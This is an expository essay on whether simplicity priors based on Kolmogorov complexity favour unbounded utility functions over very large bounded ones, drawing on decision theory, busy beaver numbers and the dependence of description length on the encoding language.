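# Simplicity Priors over Utility Functions: Unbounded Objectives and Very Large Bounded Ones

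## What is being compared: objectives, bounds and description length

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent's choices might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose, and AI engineers use similar functions, called reward functions, to train systems. The word *objective* here covers both kinds of function, and the agent maximises its objective's expected value. Often nobody knows for certain which objective an agent has or should have. One starting point is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to objectives with shorter descriptions before any evidence arrives.

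One utility function might increase without limit as the amount of some good grows, while another matches it up to a gigantic finite value and then stays constant. Both lead to the same choices in every ordinary case, so the length of their descriptions may be the only way left to distinguish them. Whether it does distinguish them, and whether that should matter, depends on definitions from decision theory and the theory of computation.

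### Expected utility and its free scale

An agent rarely knows which outcome an act will have, so decision theory works with averages. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o given A times the utility of o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Choices based on expected utility depend on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes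 keep the same order, but the expected utility is 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it, so the walker should leave it.

The scale and zero point of a utility function don't affect how it ranks acts. Replacing U with xU + y, for any positive x and any y, changes each act's expected utility from EU to x × EU + y, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the ranking stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that reward functions can be rescaled and shifted in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet a short list of conditions, some utility function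 represents them, and the preferences determine that function except for its scale and zero point.

The numerical size of a "very large bound" means nothing by itself, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant changes its bound but not the choices it leads to. For example, the objective min(n, N) counts units of a good up to N and is flat afterwards. Dividing it by N gives values from 0 to 1, with each unit up to N worth 1/N of the range, but it is still the same objective. Conversely, 10^100 × min(n, 1) has a maximum of 10^100 but describes an agent that a single unit satisfies completely.

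Rescaling an objective, by multiplying it by a positive number x and adding a number y, does not change the ratio of its full range (top minus bottom) to the gain from one ordinary unit. Both the range and the gain are multiplied by x, and y cancels in both subtractions. For min(n, N) the ratio is N, and a very large bound is one for which this ratio is very large. Rescaling also doesn't change whether an objective is bounded, since x × n + y still exceeds every finite number as n grows.

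### Unbounded, infinite, capped, saturating

An unbounded objective need not assign infinite value to any outcome. The function U(n) = n, where n is a number of units, has no upper bound, but its value is finite for every n, even 10^100. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum essay in favour of bounded utility functions, points out that a count of paper clips likewise has no upper limit, though no particular pile counts as infinite.

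Infinite values and unbounded finite values cause different problems. In Pascal's wager, eternal life with God has infinite value, so any non-zero probability of it outweighs every finite consideration. This violates continuity, a condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem which requires that, for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some probabilistic mixture of those two is exactly as good. In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and a first head on flip n pays 2^n. Every prize is finite, but the expected payout is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which has no finite sum. An unbounded objective has the same problem if the prizes are in utility.

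Three objectives serve as examples from here on. Each belongs to an agent that values the number n ≥ 0 of some good, so the lower bound is always 0 and only the upper bound is in question. The unbounded objective is U(n) = n. The capped objective is U(n) = min(n, N), with N = 10^100, which is far larger than the usual estimate of about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The saturating objective is U(n) = n/(n + s), which always rises but never reaches 1. The number s sets how fast it rises, and the objective equals 1/2 at n = s. The table uses s = 10^100 and multiplies the saturating objective by s, which puts all three on one scale without changing the agent's choices.

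| Objective | Value of 1,000 units | Value of 10^100 units | Value of 10^101 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, n | 1,000 | 10^100 | 10^101 |
| Capped, min(n, 10^100) | 1,000 | 10^100 | 10^100 |
| Saturating, s × n/(n + s) | 1,000, less about 10^−94 | 0.5 × 10^100 | about 0.91 × 10^100 |

If each agent can choose between 1,000 units for certain and an even chance of 3,000 or nothing, all three take the gamble. The unbounded and capped objectives lead to the same choice whenever no possible outcome exceeds N, because they are the same function in that range. For outcomes far below N, the saturating objective differs from them too little to matter except in near-ties. The agents choose differently between 10^100 units for certain and an even chance of 10^101 or nothing. The unbounded objective values the gamble at 5 × 10^100, so that agent takes it. The capped objective values the gamble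 at 0.5 × 10^100 and the sure thing at 10^100, while the saturating objective values them at about 0.45 × 10^100 and 0.5 × 10^100, so both of those agents refuse the gamble.

The unbounded and the saturating objective rank all certain outcomes in the same order, with more being better. They differ only in how they rank gambles, as do the two versions of the umbrella problem.

### Description length

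Measuring the length of a description requires a language, usually a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Kolmogorov complexity measures an object's regularity and has little to do with its size. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare "one billion" with a number of the same order that takes some fifteen words to spell out. Most objects are like the second number in having no short description. Of all 100-bit strings, at most one in 1,024 has a program of 90 bits or fewer.

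K(U) is the length of the shortest program that takes any outcome as input and returns its value under the objective U. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses the same measure, the number of bits needed to specify a utility function on a given general-purpose machine. Since rescaled versions count as one objective, it seems natural to take the shortest program among all of them. For the capped objective, the choice of scale hardly matters because a program for min(n, N) already contains N, and dividing by it adds only a few bits.

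K has two limitations. First, its value depends on the encoding language, though for any two general-purpose languages the values differ by less than a constant that is the same for all objects. Second, no program can compute K for arbitrary inputs. A program for an objective shows that K is at most that program's length, but it is often impossible to prove that no shorter program exists.

The programs must also be self-delimiting, meaning that a machine reading one from left to right can tell where it ends. Grünwald and Vitányi give a small code with this property, in which 0 stands for 1, 10 for 2, 110 for 3 and 111 for 4. Because no code word is the beginning of another, the string 0111100 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0, which stand for 1, 4, 2 and 1. If 0 and 00 were both code words, a reader could not tell whether 00 was one word or two.

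This condition lets description lengths serve as probabilities. Suppose a fair coin supplies the machine's input bit by bit. The chance that the flips begin with a particular program of length L is 2^−L. Because no program is the beginning of another, a given run of flips can begin with at most one program, so these chances add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. In the four-word code, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Without the condition, the sum can diverge, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) warns. If every string of bits counted as a program, there would be 2^L programs of each length L, each with weight 2^−L, so every length would add 1 to the sum and the total would be infinite.

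### The simplicity prior

The simplicity prior gives an item x a weight of 2^−K(x). These weights sum to less than 1, and dividing each by the total turns them into probabilities with the same ratios. Grünwald and Vitányi call the result "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

Suppose the shortest program for one objective is 200 bits long and the shortest for another is 210. The ratio of their prior weights is 2^−200 / 2^−210 = 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. Programs of 50 and 60 bits would give the same ratio, since only the difference in length counts. Evidence would have to be 1,024 times as probable under the longer objective to bring the two to even odds. Each extra bit halves an objective's weight, and twenty extra bits cut it by a factor of more than a million, so apparently trivial differences in how an objective is written down can change its weight a great deal.

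K is undefined for an objective that no program computes, so the prior gives that objective no weight. This restriction is substantive, but all three running examples easily satisfy it.

### Weights on objectives, weights on worlds

Much of the theoretical work that uses these weights applies them to hypotheses about the world rather than to utility functions. The standard case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises it to a wide class of utility functions. The agent's beliefs are a mixture of possible environments, in which environment ν has weight 2^−K(ν). The utility function is supplied from outside, with no penalty for its length. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise places a prior over programs that model the environment and separately assumes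 a utility function with values between 0 and 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann do the reverse. They imagine an observer who knows the environment perfectly, knows everything a human would do in it, and is trying to work out what the human wants. The observer has no uncertainty about the world, so the simplicity prior applies only to pairs of a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour.

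The two uses are easy to confuse because some formalisms merge them. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a general measure of machine intelligence, assigns the weights to environments, which also produce the rewards. A single description length therefore covers both the physics and the rule for assigning rewards.

In the formula for expected utility, the prior over worlds supplies the probabilities P, while the prior over objectives concerns which U to use. Changing the prior over worlds can drastically alter how an objective behaves without changing its description length, K(U), which does not affect either of the following results. Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* supposes that each planet is worth 1 and that the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2^−n. This objective is unbounded, but its expected value is only 2. By contrast, de Blanc (2009),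 in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, found that under a prior that favours simple worlds, expected utility gives no way to choose between policies for a broad class of unbounded objectives.

### Three questions that run together

The argument from simplicity has three steps: the unbounded objective is simpler, so an agent probably has it, so we should expect the agent to act on it. Each step can fail even if the other two hold.

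Which objective has the shorter description is a matter of mathematics once someone has fixed the encoding language. Nobody's values enter into it.

A person can accept the ranking of objectives by K and still decline to use it as a prior, because which objective should get more prior weight is a question about good reasoning. A better measure of simplicity might also count a program's running time, a variant that Armstrong and Mindermann consider. Or an objective might deserve no weight, however short its program, if expected utility breaks down under it.

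Which objective determines an agent's decisions depends on the stakes as well as the weights. An agent might be unsure whether its objective is unbounded or capped at 10^100 units, give the capped objective 1,024 times the weight, and add up the weighted scores. It must choose between 10^100 units for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 10^104 units or nothing. Under the capped objective, the sure thing is better by 5 × 10^99, which becomes about 5 × 10^102 after multiplying by the weight of 1,024. Under the unbounded objective, which has a weight of 1, the gamble is better by about 5 × 10^103. The gamble's weighted advantage is nearly ten times larger, so the agent chooses it even though it thinks the unbounded objective is very probably wrong. But expected utility theory also permits dividing the unbounded objective by 1,000, and then the sure thing scores higher.

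## The view that an unbounded objective is simpler

A program for the objective n only has to return its input, while a program for min(n, 10^100) also has to contain a description of 10^100 and compare the input with it. So anyone who favors shorter descriptions seems to have a reason to prefer the unbounded objective, even though both objectives rank the options the same way in every ordinary choice.

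Scientists reason this way about laws of nature. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) says most scientists would agree that "relativity holds everywhere" is simpler than "relativity holds everywhere except near Alpha Centauri". In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a photon that flies off to where nobody can ever see it. Supposing that it vanishes on the way requires an additional law. He argues that extra laws make a theory less simple, but extra quarks don't. The equivalent claim about objectives is that a rule that value stops at N makes an objective less simple, while extra units of value don't.

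The closest published parallel comes from the philosophy of religion. Richard Swinburne holds that an infinite degree of a property is simpler than a very large finite degree, so a God of unlimited power is a simpler hypothesis than one of enormous but limited power. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, supports Swinburne with a geometrical analogy. The curve y = 1/x climbs without limit as x approaches 0, and a curve that follows it to some great height and then bends away and stops needs a much more complex formula. The philosopher Gwiazda objects that people can understand a googolplex without understanding infinity, so infinity has no obvious advantage. That objection doesn't apply to the objective n, because its program doesn't refer to infinity and returns only finite numbers.

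These examples all concern priors over worlds. The arithmetic of program length also applies to objectives, because it doesn't depend on what the programs describe. But the reason for trusting it may not apply, because simple laws have a record of successful prediction, whereas an objective yields no predictions until someone attributes it to an agent.

### A clause and a number

The extra-clause argument becomes exact in a short derivation from standard facts about description length. Take a shortest program for an unbounded objective U and a shortest program that prints N. Put a fixed instruction in front of them: run the first program on the input, run the second, and return the smaller result. The machine can read the two in sequence because both are self-delimiting. The combined program computes min(U(n), N), which gives

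K(capped) ≤ K(unbounded) + K(N) + c

where c is the length of the instruction and is the same for every U and N.

This is only an upper limit. It leaves open whether some cleverer program could produce the cap without paying for N. For U(n) = n, none can. Take any program for min(n, N), run it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first value that is no higher than the one before. That happens at N + 1, so the search can print N. It turns any description of the capped objective into a description of N, and the search procedure itself has some fixed length d. Hence

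K(N) ≤ K(capped) + d

This is a case of a general rule in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015): applying an algorithm to an object raises its description length by at most a constant that depends on the algorithm. Rescaling offers no way out, since min(n, N)/N still stops rising at N. (The programs do have to return exact values, such as fractions, for the comparison to work.)

The second inequality gives no information about the complexity of U itself, and capping a complicated U can even shorten its description. If an intricate objective never goes below 0, capping it at 0 produces a constant, which has a tiny program. This matters for realistic objectives, since Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable account of a human's reward function and planning is highly complex. The objective n has no intricate detail above a cap, but a more complicated objective may, and the cap removes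 it. The uncapped version is then certain to be simpler only if a program could reconstruct that detail from the part below the cap.

### The odds against one cap

Under the simplicity prior, the odds in favour of n over min(n, N) are 2^(K(capped) − K(unbounded)). By the two inequalities, these odds lie between 2^(K(N) − k) and 2^(K(N) + c), where k is d plus the length of the program for n. Both k and c are fixed, so the odds grow in proportion to 2^K(N).

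A program for N can give the number of binary digits in N, so that the machine stops reading at the right place, and then list the digits. For a number with L binary digits, this takes about L + 2 log₂ L bits plus a constant, a bound that *Around Kolmogorov complexity* also gives. A number just above 10^100 has 333 binary digits, so its shortest program has at most about 350 bits plus the constant. Few numbers of that size have much shorter programs because, as with the 100-bit strings earlier, there are not enough short programs for them all. Less than one in a thousand of the numbers up to 10^100 can have a program of 322 bits or fewer. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states the general rule that 2^−K(n) is at most 1/n for most n.

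The odds against a typical cap N are therefore at least about N to 1, divided by the fixed factor 2^k. If k were 30 bits, the odds against nearly every cap close to 10^100 would be at least 2^292, or about 8 × 10^87, to 1. The exceptions are numbers with a pattern, such as 10^100 itself, which has a much shorter description than most numbers near it.

### A finite brain and an unbounded rule

A short program for n would matter little if no physical agent could have such an objective. Commenters argued about whether one could between 2008 and 2010 under *against discount rates*, a blog post by Yudkowsky. In the post, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a good matters less merely because it comes later. He also criticizes AI designers who end an agent's planning horizon after a thousand years, since such an agent would accept an action that blows up the galaxy in year 1,001.

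One commenter argued that human utility is bounded because the brain represents value through neurotransmitter levels and firing rates, which both saturate. He thought that a 16-bit number would probably cover the range, and that Occam's razor favours finite utilities that match this machinery. Several others replied that unbounded doesn't mean infinite. One said that his 1,300-cubic-centimetre brain could understand f(x) = 3x, which has no upper bound. Another said that he could express a preference about infinitely many cases in one finite statement: whenever i is less than j, he would rather have i people tortured than j.

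The function 3x shows that a rule can determine values that nobody has stored. An agent needs only enough memory to hold the rule and work out whichever value it is computing. So a finite agent can have an unbounded objective. The example doesn't show whether humans have one.

The saturating signals are better evidence on that question, but what they show depends on how the brain uses them. If a person's utility is the reading on a 16-bit scale, it has 65,536 possible values and is therefore bounded. But one commenter suggested that dopamine might mark changes in utility, rising for a while when things improve and then returning to its default level. If each added unit of utility produced one pulse of the same strength, a bounded signal could track an unbounded total.

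The appeal to Occam's razor is also partly right. A description of a brain has to include its signals anyway, so if those signals determine the bound on utility, the bound adds no further number to the description. But such a bound would be close to the utilities at stake in ordinary decisions. A bound of 10^100 corresponds to nothing in the brain's known machinery, so it would have to be specified separately.

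One participant proposed testing for an unbounded objective with a choice between n certain deaths and a gamble with a 99.999% chance of 2n deaths and a 0.001% chance of none. He claimed, correctly, that anyone who picks the certain deaths for every n has an unbounded objective. Let D(n) be the badness of n deaths. Picking the certain deaths means that D(n) < 0.99999 × D(2n), so each doubling makes the outcome at least 0.001% worse. After m doublings from one death, the badness is more than 1.00001^m × D(1), which exceeds any bound if m is large enough.

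The test is very weak at realistic death tolls, though. Thirty-three doublings take one death to about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population, and over that range D has to rise by only about 0.033%. An objective on which everyone dying is only 0.04% worse than one person dying could pass the test for every population that exists. The proof requires the condition to hold for every n, which a person can endorse only as a general rule. The doubter in the thread objected, roughly, that nobody can extrapolate a utility function to infinity from a few samples near zero.

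Saul Kripke raised the same difficulty about arithmetic, as *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains. A sceptic suggests that a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 has always used "plus" to mean "quaddition", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If the person would answer larger sums correctly, the sceptic can say that quaddition differs from addition only for numbers too large for the person to add. Like a capped objective, quaddition then agrees with the simpler alternative in every case anyone could check.

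Kripke considers the reply that addition is simpler and argues that it fails to rule out quaddition. He is looking for the fact that makes it true that the person meant addition, and prior odds aren't such a fact. By the reasoning above, though, those odds are heavily against any particular far-off break.

### All the caps together

A person can suspect that value has an upper bound without knowing what the bound is. Mark Wynn made this point against Swinburne. There is only one way to have every power but infinitely many ways to lack some, so it may be more probable that a designer is finite than infinite, even if each particular finite designer is less probable than the infinite one.

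For caps, the simplicity prior lets us calculate the total. By the first inequality, each capped objective has a weight of at least 2^−K(unbounded) × 2^−c × 2^−K(N). Adding over every N gives

total weight of capped objectives ≥ 2^−K(unbounded) × 2^−c × S, where S = Σ 2^−K(N)

S is positive, and by the Kraft inequality it is at most 1. The capped objectives together therefore have at least 2^−c × S times the weight of the unbounded one, and this fraction doesn't depend on any particular cap. If c were 12 bits and S were 1/2, the fraction would be 1/8,192. The odds in favor of the unbounded objective would then be at most 8,192 to 1, which is substantial but far smaller than 10^87 to 1.

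By the second inequality, the capped objectives have at most 2^k × S times the unbounded objective's weight. This factor can be more than 1, so the capped objectives may outweigh the unbounded one. Whether they do depends on the constants, which come from the encoding language.

Wynn's reasoning needs something like equal weights for all the possibilities, but an infinite list of caps can't have equal positive weights, because their sum would be infinite. Miller answers Wynn differently, with an example from physics. There is only one hypothesis that all protons have the same charge, but there are a vast number that all but one do, since any proton could be the exception. Yet scientists think the universal law is more probable than all the hypotheses with an exception put together, and Miller concludes that having no exceptions is itself a weighty kind of simplicity.

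Description length supports him only in part. Naming the odd proton takes bits, just as naming N does, and summing the prior over all the possible names again leaves a constant. The universal law is far more probable than a law with any one particular exception, but its advantage over the whole class of such laws, measured in bits, is at most the length of an exception clause plus another constant for the sum over names. If scientists are more confident in the law than that before they have any evidence, the extra confidence must come from something other than description length.

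A defender of the unbounded objective could reply that small caps account for most of the total prior probability of capped objectives. Caps at 1, 2 or 3 units have short descriptions, and they lead to different choices from the unbounded objective even in ordinary cases. The caps that matter here are the very large ones, so the question is how much of the total they account for.

Caps above 10^80 together get a weight of at least about 1/530, up to a fixed factor. There are 2^(L − 1) numbers with L binary digits, and the code that lists their digits gives each a weight of at least 2^−L / L², up to the same factor, so the numbers of that length together get at least 1/(2L²). Every number with at least 267 binary digits exceeds 10^80, and summing 1/(2L²) from L = 267 onwards gives the total above. For caps above 10^160, the same sum is about 1/1,070. Squaring the threshold therefore roughly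 halves the total weight, but it divides the weight of a typical single cap at the threshold by about 10^80.

A theorem in Grünwald and Vitányi generalises the point. For any computable probability distribution f over caps, the simplicity prior gives each cap at least the probability f gives it, divided by a factor of about 2^K(f). So if someone uses a short rule to spread their belief over huge caps, the simplicity prior's probability for each cap is lower than theirs by at most this factor, which depends only on the length of the rule.

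### A bounded objective with no large number in it

An objective can also be bounded without a cap. The saturating objective with s = 1 is n/(n + 1), and its program contains no number larger than 1. That program has to add one and divide, which might take ten bits more than returning n. The odds would then be 1,024 to 1 in favor of the unbounded objective.

Such small differences in complexity are a poor basis for conclusions about what an agent values. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a reward function and a planner together reproduce a human's behaviour, the negatives of both also reproduce it, with comparable complexity. If a minus sign adds too little complexity to distinguish an objective from its opposite, the extra division needed to bound an objective is hardly enough to show that an agent's objective is unbounded.

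But n/(n + 1) and n can lead to different choices at ordinary stakes. An agent that maximizes n/(n + 1) refuses the even chance of 3,000 units or nothing that all three agents in the earlier example took, because it values the gamble at 0.4998 and the certain 1,000 units at 0.999. This objective reaches half its upper bound with the first unit. The saturating objective n/(n + s) needs a large s to imitate n at ordinary stakes.

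That number, s, adds as much to the description's length as a cap does. The gain from the second unit divided by the gain from the first is s/(s + 2), whatever the scale. With s = 1, the first three values are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, so the gains are 1/2 and 1/6, and their ratio is 1/3. A short program can compute s from this ratio, so describing the objective takes at least as many bits as describing s, up to a constant.

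No formula for a bounded objective can avoid the extra description length entirely. If a bounded objective never falls as n grows and its first unit adds something, a program can search for the earliest unit that adds less than half as much as the first. The search must end, because infinitely many gains of at least half that size would exceed any bound. If the objective stays close to a straight line up to some number M, the search ends beyond M. Describing such an objective therefore takes at least as many bits, up to a constant, as describing some number larger than M.

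The ceiling can be any number larger than M, including the one with the shortest description. The argument from simplicity is therefore strong against a ceiling at a particular 100-digit number with no pattern in its digits, but much weaker against a ceiling at a round number of the same size. It gives the unbounded objective only a constant advantage over the bare claim that value levels off somewhere.

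## The view that the ranking depends on the encoding language

The length a cap adds to an objective's description depends on the notation. The table shows the length of 10^100 in five notations, and the last column gives the factor by which that added length divides the objective's weight under the simplicity prior.

| Notation | Bits for 10^100 | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 10^100 | about 10^(3 × 10^99) |
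| Elias delta code | 349 | about 10^105 |
| Rissanen's universal integer code | about 347.5 | about 4 × 10^104 |
| 64-bit floating-point number | 64 | about 2 × 10^19 |
| Exponent notation, as the text "10^100" | 48 | about 3 × 10^14 |

Unary writes a number as a row of ones with a zero at the end, so 2 is 10 and 3 is 110. The Elias delta code, which the information theorist Peter Elias devised, puts the count of a number's binary digits before the digits themselves. For example, 10^100 has 333 binary digits, and 333 is itself a nine-digit number in binary, 101001101. The code word starts with eight zeros, which indicate that the count has nine digits. The nine digits of 333 follow, and then the digits of 10^100 without the leading 1, which can be omitted because every binary number starts with it. The total is 8 + 9 + 332 = 349 bits.

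Jorma Rissanen's code gives N an idealised length, not necessarily a whole number, of log₂ N + log₂ log₂ N + ... bits, including only the positive terms, plus a constant of about 1.5. For N = 10^100, the length is 332.2 + 8.4 + 3.1 + 1.6 + 0.7 + 1.5 = 347.5 bits.

The 64-bit floating-point format stores every number in 64 bits, whatever its size, and reserves a 64-bit pattern for infinity. It can store 10^100 only approximately. If a language requires every objective to state a ceiling in this format, then min(n, 10^100) and the unbounded objective, min(n, ∞), have descriptions of the same length, and the simplicity prior for that language gives them equal weight.

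Unary and the two integer codes can't exploit the pattern in 10^100, but a general-purpose language can encode it as a short loop that multiplies 1 by 10 a hundred times. K(10^100) is therefore a few dozen bits or so in most ordinary languages.

The choice of language matters much less for a number chosen by 332 coin tosses. The earlier counting argument, which shows that nearly every number up to 10^100 needs more than 322 bits, assumes only that the language's programs are self-delimiting strings of bits. Another language may have short programs for different numbers, but not for many. So the number of bits needed to specify a cap at 10^100 varies a good deal between languages, while a typical cap of similar size needs at least about 320 bits in all of them.

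### Enormous numbers with short descriptions

Some numbers far larger than 10^100 have shorter descriptions than a typical number of about that size. One way to write them is Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 10↑100 is 10^100. Two arrows make a tower of exponents. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 2↑↑↑3 is 2↑↑(2↑↑2) = 2↑↑4 = 65,536. 2↑↑↑4 is a tower of 65,536 twos, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is 2↑↑↑4.

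Each of these numbers comes from a fixed rule that a computer could in principle follow. The busy beaver function grows faster than any function that such a rule can compute. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 using Turing machines, simple devices that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n entries in its table. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine of this size that eventually halts when started on a blank tape.

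No program can compute S(n) for every n, or even a number guaranteed to be at least as large. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given machine halts, because a machine still running after that many steps will never stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for all machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 25-state machine, already built, that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. Anyone who knew S(25) could, in principle, settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps.

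The first four values of S were known by 1983. Blanchard and colleagues added the fifth with a computer-checked proof. Only lower bounds are known for six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor called mxdys found the current record holder in June 2025.

| States | Bits needed to pick out one machine | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
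| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 |

The middle column comes from counting the machines. An n-state machine has a transition table with 2n entries. Each entry either halts the machine or specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, which makes 4n + 1 possibilities for each entry. For five states this gives 21^10, or 16,679,880,978,201, the number of machines Blanchard and colleagues had to deal with, and a 44-bit number can identify any one of them.

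The arrows in the last row apply from right to left. A tower of a little over eight tens gives the height of a second tower, whose value gives the height of a third. The 2022 record was much smaller, at 10↑↑15.6, yet Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that putting a digit on every atom in the universe wouldn't bring anyone noticeably closer to writing out even that number. The exact value of S(6) may remain unknown for a long time. At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki still listed 608 six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, that nobody had formally proved to halt or to run forever.

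A program can run the record holder, count its steps and print the total. The program's length is 56 bits plus a fixed overhead for the running and counting. If that overhead is less than about 260 bits, a cap at this total has a shorter description than almost any cap near 10^100, so raising a cap enormously can make an objective simpler.

Even among small languages, programs of the same length can produce numbers of very different sizes. In a discussion headed *BusyBeaver(6) Is Quite Large* (2025), the computer scientist John Tromp compares Turing machines with lambda calculus, a language made only of functions. He says that 49 bits of lambda calculus are enough to exceed Graham's number, a bound from combinatorics that is vastly larger than anything a six-state machine is known to reach. There are about 78 billion lambda programs of at most that length, compared with some 400 trillion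 distinct six-state machines, so lambda calculus reaches much larger numbers with far fewer programs. The May 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) lists the sizes at which several other small languages pass Graham's number. Nobody designed these languages with utility functions in mind, but the length of the program needed to describe an enormous utility cap still depends on which one is used.

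### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The usual answer to worries about language is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two general-purpose languages, and let i be the length of the shortest interpreter for V written in U. Anyone who has a V program for x can put the interpreter in front of it and get a U program for x. Hence

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + i

for every x. With an interpreter for U written in V, of length j, the same reasoning gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + j. The two measures therefore never differ by more than the larger of i and j, however complicated x is. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, remarks that this is good enough when the strings are long, but not when they are short, as they often are in artificial intelligence and physics.

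The theorem is most useful for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that a predictor using Solomonoff's prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, with the limit depending on the program's length. A different language adds a constant to that limit. Someone who starts with a poor language makes some extra mistakes, but after that the predictions depend mainly on the data.

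The dispute about caps, though, is over a single gap, G = K(capped) − K(unbounded) for one particular cap, and the theorem lets G change with the language. Moving from U to V can lengthen each objective's shortest description by at most j bits or shorten it by at most i bits, so G can shift by up to i + j bits in either direction. If both interpreters take 200 bits, the shift can be as large as 400 bits. In an ordinary language, G is perhaps a few dozen bits for the cap 10^100 and around 330 bits for a typical cap with about as many digits. Both gaps are smaller than 400 bits, so the theorem allows the ranking to reverse in either case.

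Observing ordinary choices leaves the odds between n and min(n, 10^100) at their prior value, because the two utility functions agree on every such choice. A long run of observations can overcome a 400-bit disadvantage in the prior when two hypotheses predict different things.

### Machines that favour one objective

It is easy to build universal machines that rank the objectives in different orders, so the size of the possible shift matters more than it would if every machine gave the same ranking.

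Müller starts with a string of a million coin tosses. On a normal machine it almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, so its prior probability is about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines a second machine that prints the string if its input is 0 and, if its input begins with 1, passes the rest to the normal machine. The second machine can run every program the normal one can, but each program is one bit longer. On this machine the string has a probability of at least one half.

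The same construction works for objectives, and lengthening the prefix strengthens its effect without limit. Given an ordinary machine U, any objective f and any whole number k, we can define a new machine V that reads its input one bit at a time. If V reads a 0 among the first k bits, it stops reading and outputs f. If the first k bits are all 1, it passes the rest of the input to U.

V is universal because it can run any U program preceded by k ones, with the same result as on U. If the input bits come from fair coin tosses, V outputs f unless the first k tosses all give 1, so the probability of f is at least 1 − 2^−k. With k = 20, that is more than 99.9999%, leaving less than 0.0001% for all other objectives combined. Counting only the shortest program for each objective makes little difference. f has a one-bit program and therefore a weight of 1/2, while each other objective needs at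 least k more bits than on U, so their weights add up to at most 2^−k.

The construction places no restriction on f, which can be n, min(n, 10^100), or min(n, N) for an N with no pattern. This is also a problem for AI safety researchers who model training as a draw from a simplicity prior over the objectives that pass some test. If at least one disastrous objective and one harmless objective pass, some universal machine makes disaster almost certain and another makes it almost impossible. A simplicity prior alone therefore puts no useful limit on the probability of disaster. Such a limit would require a language that reflects which objectives training produces easily.

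This is consistent with the inequality K(N) ≤ K(capped) + d, which holds in every language, because d depends on the language. Suppose f is min(n, N) for a patternless 333-bit N. On V, the shortest program for this objective is one bit long, but the shortest program that prints N is still K_U(N) + k bits long, since V can print a number only by going through U. The constant d is the length of a procedure that runs any capped objective's program and searches for the point where the values stop rising. On V, that procedure must include a copy of V, which contains N. So d is more than 300 bits, and the inequality puts no useful lower limit on the length of this particular objective's program.

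Kripke's sceptic could use the same device. A language with quaddition as a basic operation has a shorter program for quaddition than for addition. Anyone who appeals to simplicity against the sceptic first has to say why that language is the wrong one for measuring simplicity.

### Agents that never find out

If the encoding language gives an agent a strange prior, the agent may never correct it, because it may not gather the evidence it would need. Leike and Hutter showed that this can happen to AIXI, the ideal learning agent. Their theorems aren't about caps, though, because their priors are over worlds and their rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

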